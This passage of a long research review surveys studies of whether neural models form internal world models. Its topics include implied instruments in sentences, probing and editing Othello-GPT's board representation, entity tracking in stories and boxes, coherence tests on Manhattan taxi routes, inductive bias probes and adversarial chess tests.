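The experiment also has limits as evidence about next-token prediction. ALBERT learned by filling in masked words, and the decisive word comes after the blank, so a next-token model couldn't use it to fill the blank. The sentence names both men, so the model has to infer how they are connected rather than infer an unmentioned participant or instrument.

### What people add to a text

*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) compared what people and models infer when they can suggest anything. Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, both tuned models, were given 30 short texts. Each model listed what the text stated or implied as short statements with a subject, a relationship and an object, then rejected any inferences it classed as unsupported. The study used answers from 280 people, who judged the statements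 and added any that were missing.

In 56% to 75% of cases, most people agreed with the models on whether a statement was factual, deducible or wrong. On texts about social situations, the models rejected many inferences that people accepted. Mistral labelled about 23% of the statements wrong, compared with 7% for people. The difference was not significant on shorter, more factual texts. The prompts included examples of inferences to accept and reject, so these figures may partly reflect which inferences the researchers considered acceptable.

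For the social texts, people also added a median of 13 statements to Mistral's 9, and 16 to GPT-4o mini's 6. The models' lists often lacked preconditions, consequences and attributes. A slicing tool would count as a precondition, so a model could have learned that slicing takes a knife and still not list it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because each ran only once, while about 34 people on average reviewed each list for the social texts.

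De Santis and colleagues didn't test instruments specifically, and models have improved a lot since the two they used. A current chatbot would very probably say that the woman without a knife used the wire. But that answer wouldn't show what the model had learned from prediction alone, or whether it had inferred that she used the wire before anyone asked.

### Testing implied instruments directly

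Winship, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested people more directly in *Experimentally extracting implicit instruments*. They showed 96 participants sentences such as "The chef chopped an onion", followed by an unfinished sentence like "Then, taking a different". Participants saw one possible next word and a covered box. They chose the word if it was a valid continuation, and otherwise chose the box and wrote their own. Across 24 events, the word could be the implied instrument (*knife*), a less directly involved object (*bowl*), something from the same setting (*oven*) or the patient (*onion*).

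The test relies on the word *different*, because "a different knife" suggests that there was already a knife in the story. People chose the knife most often after *using*, *used* and *taking*. After *took*, they chose the onion most often, but many still accepted the knife. They also chose the knife faster than the bowl or the oven. The results for *taking* are especially informative because people can take many things besides tools.

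This rules out a loose association with kitchens, which would have favoured the oven as well, but not a strong association between *chop* and *knife*. Winship and colleagues have proposed a follow-up that would help, in which the chef chops metal and then uses either "the same knife" or "a different knife". Metal should damage a knife, so readers who track that particular knife should slow down after "the same". In Koenig and colleagues' analysis, the chef acts on the knife, which acts on the onion and changes it. The follow-up would test whether readers also notice changes to the knife.

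Researchers could give the same sentences to a base model and measure the probability of each word directly. No published study seems to have done this, or to have tested a base model on texts like those about the lost knife. It is therefore unknown whether a base model's expectation of an unmentioned instrument reflects more than typical pairings of verbs and tools, and whether that changes as models get larger.

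Finding such an instrument inside a model would also be harder than finding a named agent. The agent has its own token, but an unmentioned knife doesn't, so researchers would have to probe for it at other words, such as *sliced*, *bread* or the full stop. If they found it there, they could swap the hidden states at those words between the story with the lost knife and the story with the lost wire. A model that had already inferred the tool should then predict *knife* in the story where the knife is lost.

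## Tracking the state of games and described situations

A reader has to keep track of what is in the kitchen to work out that the woman with the lost knife used a wire. This tracking is hard to study in stories because they leave out most of the situation. In a board game, the moves determine the whole position, so researchers can check a network's internal record of each square against what is actually there.

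### A network that sees only moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, and the same disc can change colour many times during a game.

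The network, called Othello-GPT, received only the names of the squares in the order of play. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The input did not specify that there was a board, that B4 is next to C4, or that discs have colours. The network learned by next-token prediction from 20 million games of random legal moves.

On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate on unseen games was 0.02%.

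The researchers then trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the error rate of about 27% for an untrained network. Probes with one intermediate layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%. Hewitt and Liang showed that such probes can learn a task by themselves, but here they were wrong on about 25% of squares when applied to an untrained network. Most of the improvement must therefore come from what Othello-GPT learned.

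To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. If the probe reported a white disc on E6, they adjusted the hidden state in small steps until the probe reported a black one. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also draw on information that the edit hasn't touched. Changing the disc's color changes which moves are legal. If the edited board has ten legal moves, the network's ten most probable moves should be those ten, and the researchers counted each wrong or missing move as an error.

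After the edits, the network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without them. In another 1,000 tests, where the edited board was one that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network can't have memorised the right moves for these boards, so this is strong evidence that it computes legal moves from its record of the position.

The games the network learns from also affect what it tracks. The researchers edited one square at a time to see which squares affected a prediction. For the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. A copy trained on championship games also depended on many other squares, which makes sense because experts choose moves for strategic reasons. This copy was trained on far fewer games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time.

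### Looking for the wrong property

The failure of the linear probes suggested that the network had no simple code for the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found one by asking a different question. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, their probes asked whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are the accuracies at each probe's best layer:

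| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

To see why the wording matters, suppose the network stores one number, m, which is 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and another, t, which is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is.

| About to move | Disc | m | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
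| Black | Mine | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | −1 | 1 | White |
| White | Mine | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | Black |

A linear probe for colour computes a score, am + bt + c, and classifies a disc as black if the score is positive. The scores for the two black discs add up to 2c, as do those for the two white discs. The probe could classify every disc correctly only if 2c were both positive and negative, so no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can succeed because it can, in effect, multiply m by t.

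The linear probe's 75% accuracy fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified all the empty squares and assigned colours to the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time.

Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, and the rule is the same for both players. The relative code is therefore more convenient, because a network that stores "mine" and "yours" can apply one version of the rule on every turn.

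Knowing the right code also made editing easier. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, slightly fewer than the earlier, more complicated method left. They also erased discs, which left 0.02 errors per position.

The same approach found a linear representation of the discs that the latest move had flipped. When the researchers subtracted it for one of those discs, the network's predictions mostly changed to match a board on which that disc had kept its old colour, with errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore encodes what a move changes as well as the resulting position. However, late in the game it often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board.

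A search for participant roles can fail in the same way. If a language model stores which noun is the subject and whether the sentence is passive, then which noun is the agent depends on both facts together, just as a disc's colour depends on both m and t.

Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Black and white seem like natural categories to someone looking at the board, as agent and patient do to a linguist. The more ways researchers try to describe the same fact, the more likely one is to fit by chance. Edits like those to Othello-GPT are a good safeguard, because an edit based on a chance fit shouldn't change the predictions in the right way.

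### How much of the board is easy to guess

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the "mine" and "yours" probe succeeds even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer. Probes can be partly accurate when the network represents only who has played where, without working out which discs have changed colour.

To measure this, Garg trained simple classifiers on summaries of the moves that never calculated a flip. Each summary added something to the one before:

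| Information available | Accuracy on black, white or empty |
|---|---|
| The move number and the square's position | 0.62 |
| Also whether either player used the square in the last four moves | 0.66 |
| Also who played on the square, and how long ago | 0.80 |

The richest summary describes the board as it would be if no disc ever changed colour. It makes a demanding floor, because the distance from there to a perfect score is exactly what the flips contribute. Garg then placed the probes in that range:

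| Probe | Accuracy | Share of the range above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 0.74 | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 0.89 | 45% |
| Linear, mine or yours | 0.99 | 92% |

The linear probe for colour did worse than a classifier that knew only who had played on each square, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" provides very good evidence, since it recovers nearly everything the flips add. The nonlinear probe's 45% is probably too low, because Garg trained it on far fewer positions than Li and colleagues used. A floor that included a rough estimate of the flips would lower all three percentages.

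In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board, and the features they learned were very similar.

### One network, several sets of rules

Othello-GPT had only one game to learn, while a language model reads about situations that follow many different rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, came a little closer to this by training small transformers on mixtures of two games. One was usually ordinary Othello, and the other was a variant:

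| Variant | Difference from Othello |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | A move flips only the discs at the two ends of a trapped row |
| DelFlank | A move removes trapped discs, and the starting position and legal moves also differ |
| Iago | The rules are the same, but the tokens for the squares are scrambled |

The networks represented the board with a common structure across games. When the researchers used a probe trained on Othello to edit the board in NoMidFlip or DelFlank, the edit worked nearly as well as one based on the variant's own probe. In the Iago mixture, the codes for the two games at first looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. A single rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random codes rotated to match as closely as possible, which indicates that the network had learned the same board structure under both games' sets of names.

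Sharing a board between games is difficult when their rules differ, because the same opening moves can be legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but leave different discs on the board. The best prediction is then a weighted average over the two games, like the average over possible situations in a story. Chawla and colleagues found that the network used one largely shared board and a separate signal for which game it was likely to be in. A component in the fourth layer contributed to this signal almost entirely at squares where the two games gave different results.

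The researchers then strengthened or reversed the signal, both in that component and in the parts of the fifth layer that pass it on, before any move had revealed the game. Othello's moves had initially received 0.48 of the probability assigned to moves that were legal in only one of the two games. Pushing the signal one way raised this share to 0.68, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 0.01. Pushing a different attention head in the fifth layer had no effect.

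When Othello was mixed with DelFlank instead, the network tracked the Othello board accurately (about 99% of squares) but the DelFlank board poorly (67%) on sequences that fitted both games. Such sequences were rare. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, the researchers expected about 19,500 to be possible Othello games after five moves, and only about 19 after ten. The network had effectively stopped tracking a position that almost never mattered. A language model might similarly stop tracking participant roles when other cues nearly always reveal them, though these networks were tiny and saw the two games equally often.

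### From boards to stories

The state of the world a text describes often depends directly on who played which role. After "John gave Mary the key", Mary has the key because she is its recipient. If John is in the kitchen and Mary is in the garage, the key is in the garage.

In an early study, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) probed two language models for the state of described situations in two artificial settings. One setting described the contents of several beakers and then a series of actions on them. The other came from text adventure games with rooms and movable objects. The researchers could recover the state of individual things from both models, such as what a particular beaker contained. The models had learned to represent these states mainly during their original training, rather than in later training on the task.

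That evidence was weaker than it first appeared. According to Drożdż and Heilbron's *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), Kim and Schuster argued in 2023 that most of the accuracy came from trivial cases. For example, if nobody has touched a beaker, a model can report the beaker's contents correctly by copying the opening description. The models also had an encoder that reads text in both directions, so the result doesn't automatically apply to next-token models.

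The thesis *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) added descriptions of the true state to a model's training text for the beaker task. The model then predicted both the states and the ordinary text better than one trained on the text alone. So training on the text alone had left something useful unlearned, even though the state matters constantly in this task.

Kim and Schuster designed a harder test, which Kim and colleagues (2024) describe in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 changes, such as moving a watch from one box to another. The model has to give the final contents of each box. The researchers score the boxes that have changed separately from those that haven't, which removes the benefit of copying the initial contents.

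Models trained only on ordinary text failed to track the state of described situations, even with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, which had also learned from a large amount of code, was the first to succeed. Among open models, Kim and colleagues found the ability at 13 billion parameters after training on an extra 500 billion tokens of code, and at 7 billion parameters only after 2 trillion. One plausible reason is that programs constantly change the values of variables and then use them, so a model that loses track of a value will often predict the next line badly. Losing track of something in ordinary prose leads to bad predictions less often.

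### Base models reading short stories

Drożdż and Heilbron thought the boxes task resembled running a program more than understanding a story. They wrote templates for short narratives in which characters carry up to four objects between up to four places. They tested base models by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to a correct and an incorrect ending about where an object was. People chose between two answers.

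| Reader | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 53.5% |
| People | 79.3% |
| OLMo 2 base model, 1 billion | 88.5% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 89.6% |

Pythia models reached roughly human accuracy at 410 million parameters, and models with about 70 billion were close to perfect. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer without looking back. But the models were also tested on the most complicated stories, which the researchers left out of the human test as too demanding.

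The models still did well when the researchers replaced the objects with invented words or wildly unsuitable things, so familiar associations can't explain the result. Tuning can't explain it either, because it lowered the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2's score on this test to 78.0%, even though it greatly improved OLMo 2 models' answers to direct questions. As with Mistral in the tests of swapped roles, the ability seems to come from prediction training, and tuning makes it easier to bring out with direct questions.

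Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object they asked about, so a model couldn't succeed just by naming the most recent place in the story. It might still succeed by choosing the last place mentioned in connection with that object. This is a modest kind of tracking, and it needn't involve anyone's role. A test that requires roles could use transfers between people. In the table below, each opening sentence continues with "Mary went to the garage and John went to the kitchen", and the model has to predict where the key is:

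| Opening sentence | Correct place | Last place mentioned | Place of the person named closest to *key* |
|---|---|---|---|
| John gave Mary the key. | Garage | Kitchen | Garage |
| Mary gave John the key. | Kitchen | Kitchen | Kitchen |
| Mary was given the key by John. | Garage | Kitchen | Kitchen |

Only a model that works out who received the key and then tracks that person should get all three right. Invented names and objects would make it harder to do so any other way.

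### How a model connects an object to its place

To answer any question about a box, a model needs to connect each object with the right box, which researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) is an early study of binding. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of this line of research. Given "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1", a model marks the apple and Box 0 as belonging to the first pair, and the peach and Box 1 as belonging to the second. When asked about Box 1, the model looks up that box's mark and then finds the object with the same mark. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) reported that models combine this positional method with at least two others.

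Tang and colleagues tested the role of position by intervening on CodeLlama-13B. They paired each text with a second one that had different objects in a different order, then copied the hidden state of the last word from the second text into the first at a middle layer. The model named the object in the first text that had the same position as the second text's correct answer, rather than naming that answer itself. At that layer, then, the hidden state encodes the position of the object to be named but not yet its identity.

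This resembles Smolensky's tensor products, with "first pair" and "second pair" as roles in his broad sense. Being in the first pair is unrelated to acting or being acted upon, so a model can bind things together effectively without any general code for agents or recipients.

The boxes also need updating. The same researchers trained probes on the last word before the answer, in texts with several changes. One set of probes had to locate every object, and another only had to tell whether an object was in the box that the text was asking about. These are the results for objects that the text had mentioned:

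| Information sought | Probe accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which box each object is in | Below 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Whether an object is in the box in question | Nearly 0.9 | 0.5 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information from earlier words all at once, after the text shows which box matters, rather than updating a complete record of the boxes as it processes the text. Othello-GPT behaves differently, probably because any square might affect which moves are legal, so it needs the whole board on every turn. Following a story rarely requires knowing everything at once, and a transformer can always look back at earlier words.

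Despite the low score for the complete record, the model might store the boxes in a form that nobody has thought to look for, since linear probes once failed to find the Othello board too. But its mistakes also suggest that it isn't updating a record. When an object is removed from a box in the text, the model marks the object in a way that makes its name a less likely answer to questions about any box, whereas a model with a proper record would remove it from one box only. The researchers used this finding to predict new kinds of failure, confirmed that they occurred, and partly fixed them by cancelling the mark.

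If models treat giving in the same way, their hidden states may not encode that Mary has the key as soon as they have read "John gave Mary the key." The model could keep the giver, the recipient and the key connected to the verb, and compute who has the key only when a later sentence depends on it. A probe for the key's holder would then fail at the full stop but succeed after "The person with the key was". Researchers who probed only at the full stop could wrongly conclude that the model had lost track of the key.

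### Maps of places and dates

Language models also contain information about parts of the world that no single passage describes. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 the names of places, people and works, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the hidden state at the end of each name. The probes scored high, and many people took this as evidence that the model had learned a map of the world from text.

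In their paper defining world models, Li and colleagues want more evidence before concluding from this study that the language model has learned a world model of geography. They point out that a table of which words appear together already contains a rough map, since texts that mention Lyon also tend to mention Grenoble. A simple mathematical summary of such a table does almost as well on some tests as word vectors from a purpose-built method.

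Garg measured a different source of easy information, the spelling of the names. "Iowa's Dallas County", for example, contains the name of the state. The floor here is the score of a classifier that sees only short sequences of letters, and all the scores are R² values, where 1 would be perfect:

| Names | Spelling alone | Llama-2-70B probe | Share of the range above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
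| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Entertainment titles | 0.16 | 0.89 | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 54% |

A name's spelling provides a surprising amount of information about where a place is or when a work appeared, but the model clearly contains much more for most places and works. This comparison doesn't address the objection about words that appear together, because spelling contains no information about which names occur in the same text. Testing that objection would require a baseline built from co-occurrence statistics, which would probably score higher than the spelling baseline.

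Even if the map came entirely from such statistics, the model would still have learned it through prediction, since its input is a name and not a table of counts. The objection is about what kind of knowledge this is. A model could place Lyon near Grenoble because the two names appear in similar contexts, without being able to use the distance between them for anything. The map also stays the same from one sentence to the next, so it is weak evidence about whether a model can track a key as it passes from one person to another.

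Even the basic claim is doubtful for New York City. The 70-billion-parameter model's score is within the margin of error of the spelling floor, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score of 0.22 is below that floor. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might be forming maps of individual cities, but larger models could also be better at using the borough names and street numbers in an address. When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole boroughs out of the probe's training, the probe located places in those boroughs only slightly better than chance.

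## Whether accurate predictions come from a coherent model

"John gave Mary the key" and "Mary was given the key by John" describe the same event, so a model that tracks states should predict that Mary has the key after either sentence. "Mary gave John the key" leads to a different state, in which the model should predict that John has it. A model is coherent if it treats histories that lead to the same state alike and distinguishes histories that lead to different states.

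*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies coherence in worlds with a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The paper proves that a model that always identifies exactly which next tokens are legal must also be right about which longer sequences are legal. But a model that is nearly always right about the next token may not track the state at all. In the paper's example, two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns until it is full. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the earlier moves, is wrong only when a column is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, the model is right in more than 99% of possible positions, because all seven columns are still open.

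### Two tests on a four-street grid

Imagine a town with two streets running east–west and two running north–south, which cross at four corners. A taxi starts at the south-west corner. The turns "north, east" and "east, north" both take it to the north-east corner, where it can go south or west. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the next turn (the numbers are invented):

| Turns so far | South | West |
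|---|---|---|
| North, east | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| East, north | 0.005 | 0.995 |

The model's top prediction is legal both times, so a test of top predictions alone would not detect a problem. Vafa and colleagues' compression test instead checks which turns the model accepts, meaning those it gives a probability above 0.01. This model accepts "west" after one history and rejects it after the other, as if the north-east corner were two different places. In the full test, the researchers generate 30 complete continuations that the model accepts after one history. The model fails if it rejects any of them after the other.

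The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states. In the taxi data, a state includes the destination as well as the current corner. Suppose two taxis are both at the south-west corner, one bound for the south-east corner and the other for the north-east. Both can go north or east, so the next turn doesn't distinguish them, but the continuation "east, end of journey" is legal only for the taxi bound for the south-east corner. The model's recall is the share of such real differences that it reproduces, and its precision is the share of the differences in its output that are real.

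### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to a real map by turning New York taxi journeys into lists of turns. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections, but the training data contained only each journey's start, destination and turns. One model was trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under varied traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets.

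| Training routes | Top turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Varied traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low compression and distinction scores suggest that the shortest-route model wasn't using one consistent map, even though it found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. The usual measures had indicated that all three models learned the map.

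The compression scores probably make the models look worse than they are. In the four-street town, a taxi that has gone "north, east" would double back if it turned west. Shortest routes never double back, so a model could represent the street and still give the turn a very low probability. Vafa and colleagues found that the shortest-route model's compression was worse at intersections with more two-way streets, which fits this explanation.

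The random-walk model's score of 0.50 also reflects how strict the test is. If each of the 30 continuations has about 50 turns, the model has to be consistent on all 1,500 turns to pass. A model that was inconsistent on only one turn in 2,000 would fail for about half of all pairs. When the researchers checked only the next turn, the random-walk model scored 100%.

Detours provide stronger evidence of a problem, because a driver with a map could recover from an unexpected turn. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 1% of turns, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half of its turns replaced.

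Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk model's routes. They used real streets wherever a route allowed it, and added a false street only when the model took a turn that didn't exist. The map had streets pointing in impossible directions and passing over other streets. About 20% of the routes were invalid, because these journeys were less like the training data than those in the other tests. When the researchers put random errors into the same share of correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. So the model's mistakes were not just isolated slips in describing a correct route.

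Zhong and colleagues repeated the shortest-route experiment and got similar results from next-token training, with a compression score of 0.108. Training the model to predict eight tokens at once, with their additional training targets, raised the score only to 0.143. The choice of routes affected the score much more.

### Othello games and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello when they tested the original Othello-GPT, trained on random legal games, and a version trained on championship games. The random-game model scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression, so when two move sequences led to the same board, it nearly always treated them differently.

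A preference for good moves can't easily explain that failure, since the best move depends on the board and not on the order of earlier moves. Detours had a similar effect to the one in Manhattan. When the researchers replaced 10% of the championship model's moves with random legal ones, only 5% of its games stayed legal, compared with 97% for the random-game model.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible. On this measure, called compression, GPT-4 scored 0.21 and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. These models are now old, all had training beyond next-token prediction, and they answered in words after reasoning step by step, so the results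 are weak evidence about base models.

### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model generalises when it learns a new task from limited data. The examples usually fit many rules, and a learner's tendency to prefer some of them is called its inductive bias. A model that has learned how a world works should prefer rules that depend on the state of that world.

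The researchers trained a transformer on planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which follows Newton's law:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. When the training included the correct force for 1% of the positions in our solar system, the model predicted the force at the other positions poorly. The researchers then tuned it on thousands of systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every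 time.

That comparison somewhat favours the simple method, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit and is therefore difficult to infer from positions. The researchers made the task somewhat easier for the transformer by including two labelled positions from every test system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but that model also produced a nonsensical formula. The failure is therefore fairly convincing evidence that the model didn't use Newton's law on the new task.

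This result is weaker evidence that the model hadn't learned the law, because a model can evidently know a law and fail to recognise where it applies. The researchers also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions and a few of the force values, without identifying the values as forces. Masses stay the same within one solar system, so the models only had to notice that the values were inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Most of their predictions were poor, even though all three can state Newton's law when asked.

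### The inductive bias probe

The orbit study was one use of what Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't try to read the state from a frozen model. For Othello, it works as follows:

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all move sequences leading to the same board have the same label.
2. Tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences.
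3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of labels.

The results provide two scores:

- Respecting state: P(same prediction | same board)
- Distinguishing state: 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They ran the same test on a simple world in which an agent moves along a line of five positions. These are the results for transformers:

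| World | Earlier training | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five positions | None | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Five positions | Next-token prediction | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Othello | None | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Othello | Next-token prediction | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Next-token training made the Othello transformer no better at respecting state and worse at distinguishing it. But predicting random labels is an unusual task. If a model has a simple code for each square, boards that differ by one disc have similar codes, and a model using those codes would tend to give the boards the same label. It would then score low on distinguishing state even if it encoded the board perfectly.

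Next-token training helped much more on tasks that depend on the board in an ordinary way. After next-token training, the transformer judged whether black or white had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% without it. So the training had taught the model something useful about the board, even though it didn't help with the random labels.

Vafa and colleagues then asked what the models were using to generalise, if not the full board. Two different boards can have the same legal next moves. The trained transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing such boards, compared with 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. Four other kinds of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers tuned one of these, Mamba, to predict the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

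The models therefore seem to generalise partly from the set of legal next moves. This may not explain the whole gap, because boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common. It also doesn't show that the models don't represent the rest of the board, since a disc that makes no difference to the next move can matter several moves later.

### Searching for moves that cause mistakes

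Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for positions in which chess models break the rules. An adversary played white against a model playing black, always choosing the legal move that made an illegal reply most probable. The adversary succeeded if the model ever predicted an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game had ended.

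| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary test games | Games in which the adversary succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 97.2% |
| 16 million human | 99.85% | Just under 40% |

The model trained on human games looks much more reliable, but only in positions that resemble those games. When each game began with 60 random legal moves, the adversary's success rate against that model rose to 86%. The random moves serve the same purpose as a detour, and the result suggests that the model had learned human patterns of play better than the rules of chess.

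An adversary needs only one mistake per game, so we can infer little from these rates about ordinary play. In about half of the adversary's successes against the 10-million-game model, the model wrongly predicted that the game had ended. This breaks the rules, but it doesn't mean the model had lost track of the pieces. Even so, when the model played both sides without an adversary, it made a mistake in 26% of games.

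A different adversary tested whether the models used their internal record of the board by choosing moves that made a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the model relied on the same information as the probe, this should have been a good way to cause illegal moves. Against the 10-million-game model, it caused one in 54% of games, compared with 67% for an adversary that moved at random. When it caused an illegal move, that move was also illegal on the probe's board 86% of the time. The probe could therefore usually read enough information from the model to rule out the move, but the model still played it.

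Training the models to report the board as well as the next move made the probes almost perfectly accurate but barely affected how often the main adversary succeeded. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the boards found by probes play no causal role in predicting moves.

Balogh and Jelasity's evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because their probes read only the last layer. An earlier layer could use the board to choose a move, leaving a copy of the board in the last layer that the network no longer needs. The two also found that changes to the last layer that would improve the board reading were almost perpendicular to those that would improve the move prediction, but two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular too. Other researchers had edited the board inside Othello-GPT at several layers. Balogh and Jelasity made no such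 edits to their network, so their results don't undermine the evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board. Their results do show that a network can make illegal moves even when a probe reads the board from it very accurately.

### A collection of local rules

Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board, but it may not apply one general rule to every part of it. A 2024 analysis suggested that the network works out the position with many separate rules, each covering a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. A rule like this can be wrong when one of those squares already belongs to the other player, so other parts of the network have to correct it.

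Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activity from a short series of questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees' predictions left the network's moves mostly legal, while removing them sharply reduced accuracy.

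The researchers also tested whether the neurons had the specific functions that the trees described. A move to H3, for example, might be legal because of a diagonal or because of a row. They switched off the neurons for one such pattern and measured how often the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value. Outside the centre of the board, this happened in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% where only a different pattern did. The neurons' effects are therefore quite specific, but the probability usually didn't fall that far, so the network must have other ways of recognising that the move is legal.

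Vafa and colleagues cite the 2024 analysis as support for their view that such models rely on heuristics instead of a coherent world model. However, coherence depends on how a model treats different histories, and enough local rules can treat them correctly. The random-game Othello-GPT that appears to work this way also scored 0.98 on compression. A transformer has to check all the squares at once in a few layers, so a separate check for each square may be an efficient solution.

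Local rules are more of a problem for generalisation. If the network learned each diagonal separately, practice with one wouldn't help it with another that rarely appeared in training. This resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's worry about networks with a separate, unrelated feature for each participant in each role.

### Recognising a move that breaks the rules

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 whole games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. Every move was legal in 885 of the games, which works out to about one illegal move in every 475. This error rate is higher than in the original tests, partly because those counted only the network's top prediction.

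The researchers then replaced a move in existing games with an illegal one and trained linear probes on the hidden state at that move. One probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another classified moves into four types with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The types were legal moves, moves to an occupied square, moves that trapped no discs, and moves that would have been legal for the other player.

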